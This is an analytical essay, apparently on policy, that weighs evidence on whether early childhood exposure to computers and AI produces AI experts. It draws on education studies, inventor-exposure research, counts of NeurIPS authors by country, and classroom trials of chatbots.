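A student who first tries programming at university is behind classmates who have done it for years. The early-exposure argument depends on that gap lasting. *Prior Programming Experience* (Bui, Sibia and colleagues, 2023) found that beginners at the University of Toronto got about one letter grade less than experienced students in the first programming course, and that the gap was still there in the second. It made little difference whether the experienced students had learned in a class or informally.

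The gap looks smaller in *"Cowboy" and "Cowgirl" Programming* (Chen, Jeckel and colleagues, 2019), which used national survey data on 8,891 students who took introductory computer science at 118 American colleges in autumn 2015. More than three-quarters had neither taken a programming class nor programmed on their own. After adjustment for mathematics scores, parents' education and other differences, students who had programmed on their own scored about 2 points higher out of 100 than those who had not. Students who had only taken a class showed no such advantage.

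If a school class gives so little head start, Maryland's courses may have worked mainly by getting students interested. Liu and colleagues think interest and preparation probably both played a part, since some of the extra majors finished the degree. Chen's self-taught programmers, who learned years before ChatGPT existed, also liked computing more, which accounted for nearly half of their advantage in grades. Their enthusiasm may have led them to start programming.

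Beginners did catch up at Carnegie Mellon, which has one of the best computer science departments in the world. Margolis and Fisher followed the students who arrived in 1995 through all four years of the degree, and found that earlier programming experience was a poor predictor of success there. Their article *Unlocking the Clubhouse*, which has the same title as their book, describes how the university let beginners and experienced programmers start in different courses, with enough time for both to reach the same point before graduation. Toronto's beginners might have done better with a similar arrangement.

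Carnegie Mellon's beginners were not typical students. The programme accepted one applicant in six, and its students averaged 1460 to 1480 out of 1600 on the SAT, the American college entrance test. When it stopped considering programming experience in admissions, it kept its high standards in mathematics and science, according to an article published by the Computing Research Association. A beginner who got in was probably outstanding at something else, which would help to hide any disadvantage of starting late. But leading AI researchers are more likely to resemble these students than the average student in an introductory class, so the Carnegie Mellon result deserves more weight on the question of national expertise than its small sample suggests.

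Universities can also change who stays in the field. Long and Takahashi (2026), in *Can Curricular Reform Close the STEM Gender Gap?*, studied a liberal arts college that redesigned its introductory course to focus more on what computing can do for society. Women became more likely to major in computer science relative to men, mostly because more of the women who had planned to major in it went on to do so.

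None of these studies followed late starters into their thirties, when a lasting handicap would matter most. They also cover people who started programming late, which is a bigger gap than an age limit on chatbots would create, because a 16-year-old without a chatbot can still arrive at university with two years of Python.

### England's 2014 curriculum

In September 2014, England made computing compulsory from age five, after the Royal Society and others warned that schools taught pupils to use software and little else. The new curriculum put more emphasis on programming and how computers work. Schools also moved from the old ICT exam to computer science at GCSE, the exams pupils take at about 16.

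More people now specialise in computer science. Kemp, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of Computing Education*, report that A-level entries rose fourfold between 2013 and 2023, to 18,306. Over the same period, the number of students on first degrees in the subject in the United Kingdom rose from 14,000 to about 21,000.

Fewer teenagers now study computing in depth. The share of pupils aged 14 to 16 taking a digital qualification fell from 71 per cent in 2013 to 28 per cent in 2023. Schools cut the hours they taught computing to this age group by 59 per cent between 2010 and 2023. Girls made up 43 per cent of entries for the ICT exam in 2015 and 21 per cent of entries for GCSE computer science in 2023, though their share at A-level rose from 7 to 15 per cent.

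The number of specialists grew while the number of pupils with a basic digital qualification fell sharply. This fits the view that producing experts requires teaching a smaller number of pupils the subject properly better than the view that it requires broad contact with technology. The evidence is weak, however, because England changed its curriculum everywhere at once and has no comparison group. Computer science was also growing quickly in American universities in those years, when technology companies were hiring. The first children to study the new curriculum from the age of five are now about 17, so nobody yet knows how many will become computer scientists.

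### Fewer students and fewer first jobs

Maryland's teenagers chose their degrees when computing jobs looked secure. The study's data end in 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that AI has since taken over a growing share of programming and that hiring of entry-level software developers has slowed.

Enrolment in computing is now falling at American colleges. In spring 2026, enrolment in computer and information sciences was 8.4 per cent lower than a year earlier at four-year colleges and 11.2 per cent lower at two-year colleges, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center (2026), which collects enrolment records from colleges. Total undergraduate enrolment grew by 1.3 per cent. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer science enrollment is cooling* reports that graduate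 enrolment in computing had fallen by 14 per cent the previous autumn. Part of the fall came from a drop in international students after changes to visa policy, but a Clearinghouse researcher told Michigan Public (2026) that AI had also influenced students' choices.

The reversal is sharp at some universities. The University of Tennessee in Knoxville had 291 computer science undergraduates in 2015, 672 in 2024 and 555 in 2025, according to MarketWatch (2026). Bensen (2026) reports in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?* that Stanford awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in the subject in 2026 than in 2025, a fall of almost 14 per cent. Most of those students chose their subject a couple of years earlier, so the number of graduates elsewhere will probably keep falling for a while.

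In Britain, the number of students accepted onto computing degrees fell by 7 per cent in 2026, while acceptances across all subjects rose by 2 per cent. In *Computing's pipeline problem is more nuanced than headlines suggest*, Julia Adamson of BCS, the professional body for computing, argues that young people are finding other ways into the field. Digital apprenticeship starts in England rose by 17 per cent in 2024/25. The National Student Clearinghouse finds that American students are moving to applied and data-focused degrees and to health subjects. Some of those degrees may prepare people for AI work as well as computer science does, so a fall in computing majors need not mean an equal fall in future AI experts.

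Today's American students have had more access to computing lessons than any earlier group. The share of public high schools offering computer science rose from 35 per cent in 2017–18 to 53 per cent in 2021–22. Enrolment might have fallen further without those lessons, so the decline does not disprove the Maryland result. But it shows that students respond to the job market as young adults, whatever they did at school. A country that wants more experts can influence them at that age with scholarships, research funding and good jobs.

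A high school course may still persuade 10 in 100 students to try computer science, since curiosity does not depend entirely on salaries. The earnings gain seems less likely to last, because it came from a period when employers were competing for junior programmers. Researchers could soon test this with Maryland's records, because the youngest students in Liu and colleagues' sample, who started high school in autumn 2016, are now about 24, the age at which the 8 per cent gain was measured.

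## Growing up near inventors in the United States

Maryland's courses seem to have worked partly by interesting teenagers in a subject they would otherwise have overlooked. Children who grow up around people in a technical field may become interested in it the same way. The evidence for this is stronger than for any of the laptop programmes. It also covers whether people later patent an invention, an outcome closer to expertise than a degree.

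### Family income and mathematics scores

In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Chetty, Bell and colleagues (2019) linked patent records to tax records to identify more than a million American inventors. Parents list their children on tax returns, so the researchers could see how much an inventor's family had earned and where it had lived. They followed about 16 million people born between 1980 and 1984. Roughly 2 in every 1,000 had applied for or received a patent by 2012, when they were about 28 to 32.

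About 8 of every 1,000 children from the richest 1 per cent of families became inventors, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 from the poorer half. To test whether mathematical ability explained this difference, the researchers added school records for about 430,000 pupils in New York City. Mathematics scores from third grade, at about age eight, explained less than a third of the gap between children from the richest fifth of families and everyone else. Poor children who scored in the top 5 per cent were no more likely to become inventors than rich children who scored below average.

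By eighth grade, scores explained about half the gap, because poorer pupils had fallen further behind. Scores explained almost none of the gap between boys and girls. Only about 450 of the New York pupils became inventors, so comparisons between small groups of them are rough.

Mathematical talent at age eight is evidently not enough to make someone an inventor, but wealthy parents can give their children many advantages besides contact with inventors. Finland is a useful comparison because university is free and incomes are much more equal than in the United States. In *Parental Education and Invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023) studied 1.45 million Finns born between the early 1950s and 1981, including 9,844 inventors. Children of the highest earners were still about ten times as likely to become inventors as children of the lowest earners, much as in the United States. But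 the gap was much smaller among people whose parents had similar education.

Educated parents may pass on talent as well as advantages, so Aghion and colleagues looked for something that affected parents' education but had little to do with their talent. They used the distance from each parent's birthplace to the nearest university in the year the parent turned 19. This distance changed for many families when Finland opened new universities. They estimated that having a parent with a master's degree raised a child's chance of becoming an inventor by about 3 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 0.7 per cent. The estimate applies to families in which distance decided whether a parent went to university. It would be too high if those families had other advantages that the adjustments for local income and education missed.

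The effect of parents' education became much weaker after Finland stopped sorting children into separate school tracks and introduced comprehensive schools in the 1970s. A country may therefore be able to find some of its missing inventors by giving all children a good general education, without any special contact with technology.

American tax records do not show parents' education, so Chetty and colleagues could not make the same check. The income gap they found is therefore weak evidence about contact with inventors in particular. Their results on where children grew up are much stronger evidence.

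### Where children grew up and what they invented

Children from areas with many inventors are more likely to become inventors, but ambitious families may also be more likely to live there. To account for this, Chetty and colleagues compared families who had moved. Suppose two families move to Austin, Texas, one when their child is 10 and the other when their child is 16. Both chose Austin, but the younger child spends six more years of childhood there. The study found that children who moved to inventive areas at younger ages became inventors more often, as we would expect if growing up near inventors matters.

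The researchers estimate that children who grow up in an area at the 75th percentile for inventors per head, such as Austin, are 17 to 50 per cent more likely to become inventors than if they grew up in one at the 25th percentile, such as New Orleans. At the national rate of 2 inventors per 1,000 children, that is about 0.3 to 1 extra inventor per 1,000.

This method assumes that children's age when their family moves is unrelated to other family traits that affect whether they become inventors. But parents who care a great deal about their children's careers, for example, may try to move before secondary school. The tax records also begin only in 1996, so the comparison covers moves during the school years and provides little evidence about early childhood.

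The result is much more convincing because childhood exposure also predicted which fields people patented in. Children who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and children from Minneapolis, which has many makers of medical devices, were especially likely to patent medical devices. This was true even among people who lived in the same city as adults, so jobs at local firms do not fully explain it. The match was also very specific within families. A child whose parent had patented amplifiers was more likely to patent in amplifiers than in antennas, a closely related field.

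General advantages cannot easily explain this. A good school, a safe neighbourhood or a rich family should help a child invent in any field, and there is no reason a good school in Minneapolis would produce inventors of medical devices while an equally good one in California produced inventors of software. The children must have picked up something specific. They may have learned that such a job existed, admired somebody who did it, or known someone who could offer advice or a summer job. The records do not show which of these mattered most.

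Nearby women inventors made girls more likely to invent in the same field, while nearby men had no such effect. Chetty and colleagues estimate that if girls had as much contact with women inventors as boys have with male inventors, the gender gap in invention would fall by about half. This estimate assumes that the effect of a few women inventors would stay the same if there were many more, which goes well beyond what the researchers observed. But it is hard to explain by schools or wealth why only women inventors had this effect on girls, because areas with many male inventors also have good schools and wealth.

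### Contact with people and use of products

The early-exposure argument about AI is mostly about children's use of a product, which Chetty and colleagues did not measure. Families in Silicon Valley probably had more computers than families elsewhere, so some of the effect there could have come from using them. This explanation doesn't work for Minneapolis, where the inventions were medical devices such as pacemakers, which children would not have played with at home. The result for girls is also hard to explain this way, because they could have used a computer just as easily whether the engineers nearby were men or women.

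A law that keeps a 14-year-old off chatbots does not stop her from meeting engineers. Opponents of age limits could reply that if her town has no engineers, a general-purpose chatbot might partly replace one by explaining what the work is like and suggesting a first project. This is plausible, and it would matter most for the poor but talented children in the New York data. The study provides no evidence either way, because the people in it grew up long before such chatbots existed.

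Patents are also an imperfect measure of expertise in AI. Many AI researchers publish papers or release code without patenting anything, and many patents are worthless. Chetty and colleagues partly addressed the second problem by looking at the inventors with the most-cited patents. Women and people from poor families were as scarce in that group as among inventors generally, so some of the missing inventors would probably have produced important patents.

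The researchers calculate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and people from lower-income families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families. This is the most encouraging figure for anyone who thinks a country can gain experts by reaching more children, but it measures the size of the gap, and nobody knows how much of that gap any programme could close. As with Maryland's courses, some of the effect may also come from people switching between technical fields, which adds fewer experts than it seems to.

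### Daughters of Danish inventors

Children have more contact with a parent who invents than with any other inventor, but they also inherit that parent's genes. In *Lost Marie Curies*, Hoisl, Kongsted and Mariani (2022) found a way to separate the effects of contact and genes, using records of 1.2 million people born between 1966 and 1985 who lived in Denmark at 19. About 4 in 1,000 had applied for a European patent by 2015, when they were 30 to 49, and only 15 per cent of these inventors were women.

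The researchers looked at first-born daughters who got a younger sibling within four years. The sibling's sex is random, so daughters with a brother and daughters with a sister should be alike in talent and family background. Having an inventor parent was associated with about 15 more inventors per 1,000 among daughters with a sister, but with no difference among those with a brother. Among first-born sons, it was associated with about 30 more inventors per 1,000, regardless of the second child's sex.

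Genes cannot explain why having a brother cancels a daughter's advantage. Hoisl and colleagues think that inventors know how badly their profession treats women and so encourage a son instead, if they have one. This is a guess, because nobody recorded what the parents thought or said. But it fits another result, that the pattern was weaker when the researchers included siblings born up to eight years apart. Daughters in those families would have had more time with their parents before a brother arrived.

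The result depends on very few people. About 5 in every 1,000 Danes in these records had an inventor parent, which implies about 300 daughters of inventors in each group. An extra 15 inventors per 1,000 is about five women. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the daughters with sisters runs from about 1.5 to 29 extra inventors per 1,000.

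The Danish data also fit the American evidence on specific knowledge. Children of parents with science or engineering degrees were more likely to study those subjects. Among people who had earned such a degree, though, having an inventor as a parent predicted who would go on to invent. If this is right, children learn something from living with an inventor that a technical education does not teach, and a daughter may not learn it even in the same house.

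### Trials of role models and mentors

Researchers can test the influence of role models more directly by choosing at random which pupils meet them. *How Effective Are Female Role Models in Steering Girls Towards STEM?* (Breda, Grenet and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of nearly 20,000 pupils in French high schools, in which women who worked in science visited randomly chosen classes for one hour to talk about their jobs. Among girls in the final year of the science track, aged about 17 or 18, the visits raised the share who went on to selective science and engineering programmes from 11 to about 14 per cent. Most of the increase came from girls who were already good at mathematics. The visits had no detectable effect on what tenth-graders, who were about two years younger, chose to study.

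That is a large effect for one hour, and it came just before the girls had to choose. It doesn't suggest that earlier contact is better. But a single visit may be too little to influence a choice two years away, whereas a child in Silicon Valley lives near engineers for years.

Contact with people in a field also influences students after they turn 18. The US Air Force Academy assigns its students to professors at random, and Carrell, Page and West used this in *Sex and Science* (2010) to study the effect of having women teach the introductory mathematics and science courses. Women who had arrived with high mathematics scores were much more likely to take a technical degree if a woman taught them, while men were hardly affected. In *Female peer mentors early in college increase women's positive academic experiences and retention in engineering* (2017), Dennehy and Dasgupta describe a trial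 with 150 new female engineering students. All of those with a female mentor were still in engineering after a year, compared with 89 per cent of those with no mentor and 82 per cent of those with a male one. Each group had only about 50 students, so the 11 per cent who left engineering in the group without mentors were five or six people.

None of these researchers tracked who later became an expert, so the trials cover only the first part of the path to invention. But they show that a university can still influence talented people through the teachers and mentors it gives them.

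### Danish parents who worked with computers

A second Danish study comes closer to measuring the effect of a technology in the home. In *The long-term effect of childhood exposure to technology using surrogates*, Klosin and Mühlbach (2022) asked whether children did better as adults if their parents' jobs involved computers. They scored each occupation by how much it required people to program, enter data or otherwise work with computers, then averaged the higher of the two parents' scores over the years when a child was 5 to 15. They mostly compared siblings. If a father takes a programming job when one child is 8 and the other is 12, the younger child has four more years of exposure, although both have the same parents.

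The outcome was the children's predicted income at ages 45 to 49, since they were born between 1986 and 1990 and had not yet reached that age. The researchers used people born in the 1960s to estimate how education, job and earnings in the late twenties were related to income twenty years later, then applied the same relationship to the younger group. A large increase in a parent's computer use raised a child's predicted position in the income ranking by about 2 percentile points, or around $1,000 a year for someone in the middle of the ranking.

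This estimate is uncertain for several reasons. The facts about people's late twenties explained only about 30 per cent of the differences in later income. Their link to income may also have changed, since 18 per cent of the younger group had a master's degree, compared with 6 per cent of the older one, and a degree may raise income less when more people have it. About 70 per cent of the children had parents whose computer use barely changed, so they contributed little to the estimate. In the versions with fewer adjustments, the effect was only 1.1 to 1.8 points and was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The draft, dated December 2022, carries a warning that its "content is likely to change substantially".

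Klosin and Mühlbach recommend more computer classes in schools, but their evidence does not support this. They measured parents' occupations and had no data on whether children used computers or took computer classes. A parent who works with computers may buy one, but can also explain the work, help with a first program and know which firms are hiring. Higher income also does not measure expertise, since a child who becomes a lawyer moves up the income ranking as far as one who becomes an equally well-paid engineer.

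## Where leading AI researchers grew up

Most of the studies so far compare children within one country, but the early-exposure argument is about competition between countries. If it is right, the countries whose children had the most contact with computers a generation ago should supply most of today's leading AI researchers. In 2000, fewer than 2 per cent of people in China used the internet, compared with 43 per cent in the United States. China now supplies more than four times as many leading AI researchers as the United States.

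### Counting authors at NeurIPS

The best-known counts cover researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a yearly machine-learning conference that rejects about three-quarters of submissions. MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that closed in 2025, looked up where samples of authors from the 2019 and 2022 conferences had studied and where they worked. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2026, extended the series to the 2025 conference. Between 2019 and 2025, the share of authors with a first degree from China rose from 29 to 57 per cent, and the American share fell from 20 to 13.

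NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025. If the number of authors grew in proportion, the number with American first degrees more than doubled, and the number with Chinese first degrees grew much faster.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20 per cent of AI researchers because the conference accepts about that share of papers. This reasoning is loose, since the acceptance rate is a share of papers rather than people, and many people who work on AI never submit a paper. But NeurIPS authors have at least helped to improve or study the technology, so authorship is a closer measure of AI expertise than a computing degree or a patent.

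In the 2019 data, India had educated 12 per cent of a narrower "elite" group, more than any country except the United States, according to ThePrint's *12 per cent of elite AI researchers come from India*. China's share of that group was therefore below 12 per cent, compared with 29 per cent of the larger one.

NeurIPS data may also overstate China's share of leading researchers. The Economist points out that Chinese scientists often need conference papers to win promotion, while many of America's best researchers work in companies that publish little. In its own random sample of 600 papers from the 2025 conference, 51 per cent of authors had started in China and 12 per cent in the United States. Ma and Yang's figure of 57 per cent covers about 10,000 of the 25,677 authors. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) explains that these were the authors whose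 full career histories the researchers could trace on OpenReview, the website that handles the conference's submissions. Authors enter these histories themselves, and those who fill in every job may differ from those who do not. Either figure could be China's true share, and China has a large lead in both.

All of these counts use the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for the country of childhood. Researchers list their degrees online but seldom mention their earlier schools, and most people start university in the country where they grew up. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, call this method "a rough proxy". It would count Fei-Fei Li, one of the field's most famous researchers, as American because she took her first degree at Princeton, although she grew up in Sichuan and moved to New Jersey in her mid-teens.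 Far more Chinese teenagers go to American universities than American teenagers go to Chinese ones, so the method probably understates how many leading researchers spent their childhoods in China.

### Internet access when they were children

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates how many people in each country use the internet, and the World Bank republishes its figures. These estimates cover all ages, so they are only a rough guide to children's access. A researcher who was 30 at the 2019 conference was 11 in 2000.

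The table uses the 2019 shares that China Banking News took from MacroPolo. The third column is each country's share of leading researchers divided by its population in 2000.

| Country | Share of leading researchers, 2019 | Percentage points per 100 million people | Online in 2000 | Online in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 29% | 2.3 | 2% | 34% |
| India | 8% | 0.8 | under 1% | 8% |
| United States | 20% | 7.1 | 43% | 72% |
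| United Kingdom | 4% | 6.8 | 27% | 85% |

China and India together produced 37 per cent of leading researchers, although almost none of their children could go online. So low access in childhood did not prevent a country from producing many experts. But the third column gives some support to the early-exposure argument, because the four countries rank in the same order for leading researchers per person as for internet access in 2000. They would also rank in the same order for income, and four countries are too few to separate the effect of income from that of access. The British figure is especially rough, since 4 per cent of MacroPolo's sample of 675 is about 27 people. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives* warns that samples for some European countries are very small.

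Internet access also varied much more between countries than the number of leading researchers per person did. In 2000, Americans were about 24 times as likely as Chinese people to be online, but the United States produced about three times as many leading researchers per person.

By 2025 that threefold gap had closed. Using Ma and Yang's shares and the same populations, China had 4.5 percentage points per 100 million people and the United States had 4.6. Using The Economist's shares, the figures are 4.0 and 4.3. China had about five times as many births as the United States in the 1990s, so the United States was probably still a little ahead per child. A researcher who was 27 in 2025 was 7 in 2005, when Americans were eight times as likely as Chinese people to be online, and 12 in 2010, when Americans were still twice as likely.

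China's share of researchers rose as its children went online, but the rise began too early for childhood internet use to explain all of it. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* reports that the number of NeurIPS authors with first degrees from Chinese universities grew nearly tenfold in the decade before 2019. Most of those authors were children in the 1980s and 1990s, when hardly any Chinese homes had internet access.

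South Korea also fits the argument poorly. About 45 per cent of its people were online in 2000, slightly more than in the United States. It produced 2 per cent of leading researchers in both 2019 and 2022, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. In 2019 it produced more per person than China but far fewer than the United States or Britain.

### The children who did have computers

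National averages are weak evidence about the childhoods of a few thousand unusual people. Two per cent of China's population in 2000 was more than 20 million people, and the 2025 count includes only about 5,900 researchers with Chinese first degrees, so every one of them could have grown up with a computer. Home computers were also much more common in cities. China's statistics bureau counted about 10 per 100 urban households in 2000 and fewer than one per 100 in the countryside. If future researchers came mostly from educated families in big cities, many had much better access than the national figures in the table.

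The Chinese figures show that a country can lead in AI without giving most of its children access to computers, which weakens any argument against age limits that relies on broad familiarity with the technology. But low average access still leaves a minority of children with computers, whereas a legal age limit applies to every child, including the most talented. If contact with computers was essential for that minority, the figures are no reason to think a country could safely take it away from all children.

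China might also have produced more experts if more of its children had had computers. In 2019 it had a third as many leading researchers per person as the United States, and many talented children in its poor villages must have missed the chance to become researchers. But those children also lacked good teachers and often had to leave school before university. Computers alone might have done little for them, just as the laptops in rural Peru did not get more children to university.

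A better test would compare researchers with people who studied the same subject at the same university but did not go into research. If the researchers had started using computers earlier, that would support the argument, though children who were already keen may have sought out computers. The conference counts include nothing from before the first degree, whereas Chetty and colleagues used tax records to follow American inventors from their childhood homes.

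### Universities, mathematics and competitions

The number of science graduates explains a large part of China's lead. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of a Washington Post article by Ma. That is 3.4 times as many degrees, and China has about 4.4 times as many leading researchers, so it has only about 1.3 times as many leading researchers per science graduate.

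Those numbers follow an expansion of Chinese higher education that began in 1999. Universities and colleges admitted about 1.1 million new students in 1998 and 6.6 million in 2010. People who started university in the first years of the expansion were in their thirties by 2019, so the expansion fits the timing of the growth in NeurIPS authors better than the spread of home internet does. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* adds that about 40 per cent of Chinese students take science, technology, engineering or mathematics, roughly double the share in Western countries.

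But expansion cannot be the whole explanation, because a disproportionate share of leading researchers attended a few very selective universities. Tsinghua University in Beijing alone educated 4 per cent of the authors in The Economist's sample, compared with 1 per cent for MIT, the top American university. Tsinghua admits about 3,500 undergraduates a year, while more than nine million people in China sit the entrance exam. Mathematics counts heavily in that exam, and a pupil can prepare for it without a computer.

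Chinese schools also seem to teach mathematics well, at least in the richest places. In the 2009 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, Shanghai averaged 600 points in mathematics and the United States 487. Those pupils were about 31 in 2025, the right age to be publishing research. Shanghai's results don't represent rural China, but a country can produce leading researchers without good average results, as India has. The two Indian states that took the same test scored around 340 to 350. India's Institutes of Technology admit a tiny fraction of applicants through an exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A few excellent universities may be enough to produce a few hundred leading researchers.

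Competitions can identify such people even earlier. Kaiming He won a first prize in China's national physics olympiad, which got him into Tsinghua without the usual exam, 凤凰网 reports. He later led the work on ResNet, a way of training much deeper neural networks. According to *Nature*, the ResNet paper is the most cited research of the century so far. He was born in 1984, so he was 16 when 2 per cent of people in China were online. A physics olympiad needs no computer, though there is also an olympiad for programming. The competition may only have identified a boy who was already exceptional.

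Government money came later. China named AI a priority as early as 2012 and published a national strategy in 2017. It has added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes since 2018, according to *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, a New York Times article reprinted by WRAL TechWire. The first students on those programmes graduated around 2022, too late to explain most of the rise. The children now taking AI lessons in China's schools have not contributed to it, because they have not finished school.

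These explanations overlap, and no one can separate them by studying one country where everything grew at once. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* emphasizes "cultural and structural conditions", a phrase broad enough to cover nearly all of them. University expansion and selection by mathematics seem the most convincing because they fit both the timing and the concentration of researchers in a few universities. They mainly affect people aged about 15 to 22 and don't depend on what technology those people used as children.

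### Training experts and keeping them

The country that educates an expert may not be the one that benefits from their work. The next table shows the percentage of leading researchers who took their first degree in each country and the percentage who worked in each.

| Conference | First degree in China | Working in China | First degree in US | Working in US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29 | 11 | 20 | 59 |
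| 2022 | 47 | 27 | 18 | 46 |
| 2025 | 57 | 41 | 13 | 34 |

In 2019, about three leading AI researchers worked in the United States for every one who had earned a first degree there. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) found that 56 per cent of the researchers with Chinese first degrees were in the United States and 34 per cent were in China. Most foreign researchers in the United States had come for graduate school, and 88 per cent of the Chinese researchers who finished graduate school there stayed.

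India kept the smallest share of the leading AI researchers it educated. In 2019 nearly all of them had gone abroad, and in 2022 only a fifth were working in India. If Indian schools had produced twice as many future researchers in 1995, most of the additional researchers would have gone to American universities and companies.

Researchers who settle in the United States usually stay. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on 100 researchers from the 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, which chose leading researchers by publications and citations instead of NeurIPS papers, also found that 87 per cent of those who had come to the United States from abroad stayed. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*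 (2025) found greater losses across all sciences.

Even a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to China to found Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models now compete with American ones. Kaiming He, who did his most famous work for Microsoft in Beijing, moved in the opposite direction and now has a tenured post at MIT and works for Google DeepMind.

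China now keeps more of the people it educates. The share of its leading researchers who work there rose from 57 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025, and more leading researchers now work in China than in the United States. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that surprised American companies in January 2025, had a degree from outside China. Ma and Yang attribute the change to jobs in China's AI industry and to stricter American visa rules, both of which affect adults. In their sample, the United States still had a net gain of 2,145 researchers, while China had a net loss of 1,729. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) notes that the effects of recent American visa restrictions and research funding cuts may not show up yet, because many of these people chose where to study years ago.

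Migration could easily outweigh any effect of an age limit. Only about 35 per cent of the American-based authors in The Economist's sample had an American first degree, and about as many had a Chinese one. In the invented example used earlier, delaying first use of AI from 12 to 18 reduced a country's number of home-grown experts by a tenth. That would reduce the number of leading researchers working in the United States by about 3.5 per cent. MacroPolo calculated in 2020 that America would lose 29 per cent of its leading researchers if it sent home everyone who had come from China. A government that mainly wants more experts than its rivals can do far more, and far sooner, through visa policy than through age limits on AI.

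### When researchers first met computers and AI

Some famous AI researchers began programming as children, while others came to the field as adults. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, bought a Sinclair Spectrum with his chess winnings when he was 8 and taught himself to program it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize, was born in 1947 and grew up before home computers existed. He took a degree in experimental psychology, worked as a carpenter and started a doctorate in AI at 24. Fei-Fei Li studied physics and turned to computer vision as a graduate student, also at about 24.

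More than half of the software developers who answered a 2020 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, had written their first code by the age of 16. An early start is common among professional programmers, but nearly half of the respondents started later. Few respondents were AI researchers, and the survey, like Blyth's questionnaire, has no comparison group.

Programming is much older than the methods leading researchers now work on. Neural networks became the dominant approach after one won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. A researcher who was 30 at the 2019 conference was 23 in 2012, and probably first trained a large neural network as an adult. The people who published there, and those who built today's chatbots, became experts without having had tools like ChatGPT as children.

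This is strong evidence that a person can start late and still reach the top of the field. It is weaker evidence about competition between countries, because no country had a generation of early starters. A country whose children use chatbots from the age of 10 might overtake one whose children wait, and counting today's researchers can't rule that out. The first children to have ChatGPT at 12 are about 16 now, and few of them will publish at NeurIPS before the 2030s.

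## What trials of AI tools in education have measured

Children who had ChatGPT at 12 are still too young to be experts, but researchers have run dozens of trials in which some students got an AI tool and others did not. The trials last from a single session to two years, so they can test the argument's early steps, that access leads to use and use leads to skill, but not whether anyone becomes an expert.

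Suppose a 14-year-old does her algebra with a chatbot for a term. She may learn more algebra than she would have without it, or less. She may get better at using the chatbot, for example at asking clearer questions and noticing wrong answers. She may also learn how chatbots work, though many people use them for years without finding out. Skill with AI and an understanding of it bear directly on whether she could become an AI expert. Algebra matters less directly, because AI researchers need a lot of mathematics but can learn it without a chatbot.

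Nearly all the trials measure what students learn about a subject such as algebra, rather than what they learn about AI. In a November 2026 review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford count 52 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect, 42 of them on tools for students. They sort the outcomes into literacy, numeracy, science and technology, other academic results, and social and emotional results, with no category for skill with AI or understanding how it works. Most of the newer papers are about university students, and the evidence does not yet show whether any gains last.

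The many weaker studies can be used to support almost any view. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that Arizona pupils who regularly used an AI mathematics tutor scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in China, AI users' exam scores were about a fifth lower than non-users'. Selection could explain both results, since keen pupils may do more optional practice and struggling pupils may turn to AI for their homework. Pooling studies does not solve the problem. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit that found serious flaws in meta-analyses of AI in education.

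### Practice with AI, tests without it

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known trial with teenagers at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* reports the results for nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9 to 11, aged about 14 to 17. The trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version designed to protect learning, and the rest without AI.

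During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot got 48 per cent higher marks than pupils without AI. When they later worked without it, their marks were 17 per cent lower than those of pupils who had never had it. Bastani and colleagues conclude that these pupils had used the chatbot as a crutch. The protective version raised practice marks by 127 per cent and largely avoided the later harm, but it did not produce a comparable improvement in what pupils could do alone.

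A test taken with AI measures something different from a test taken without it. Both could matter for the early-exposure argument, since future experts will have AI at work. But someone who builds or studies AI has to notice when its output is wrong, which will be hard for a pupil who can solve problems only with a chatbot's help.

Walker and colleagues describe research that found harm beyond a single school, on an American mathematics platform. The platform presented some problems as text and others as graphs. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the text problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on the graph problems. They also did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests. Many students seem to have let a chatbot do some of their practice.

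Ordinary chatbots can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked American undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without AI, and the gain was still there a week later.

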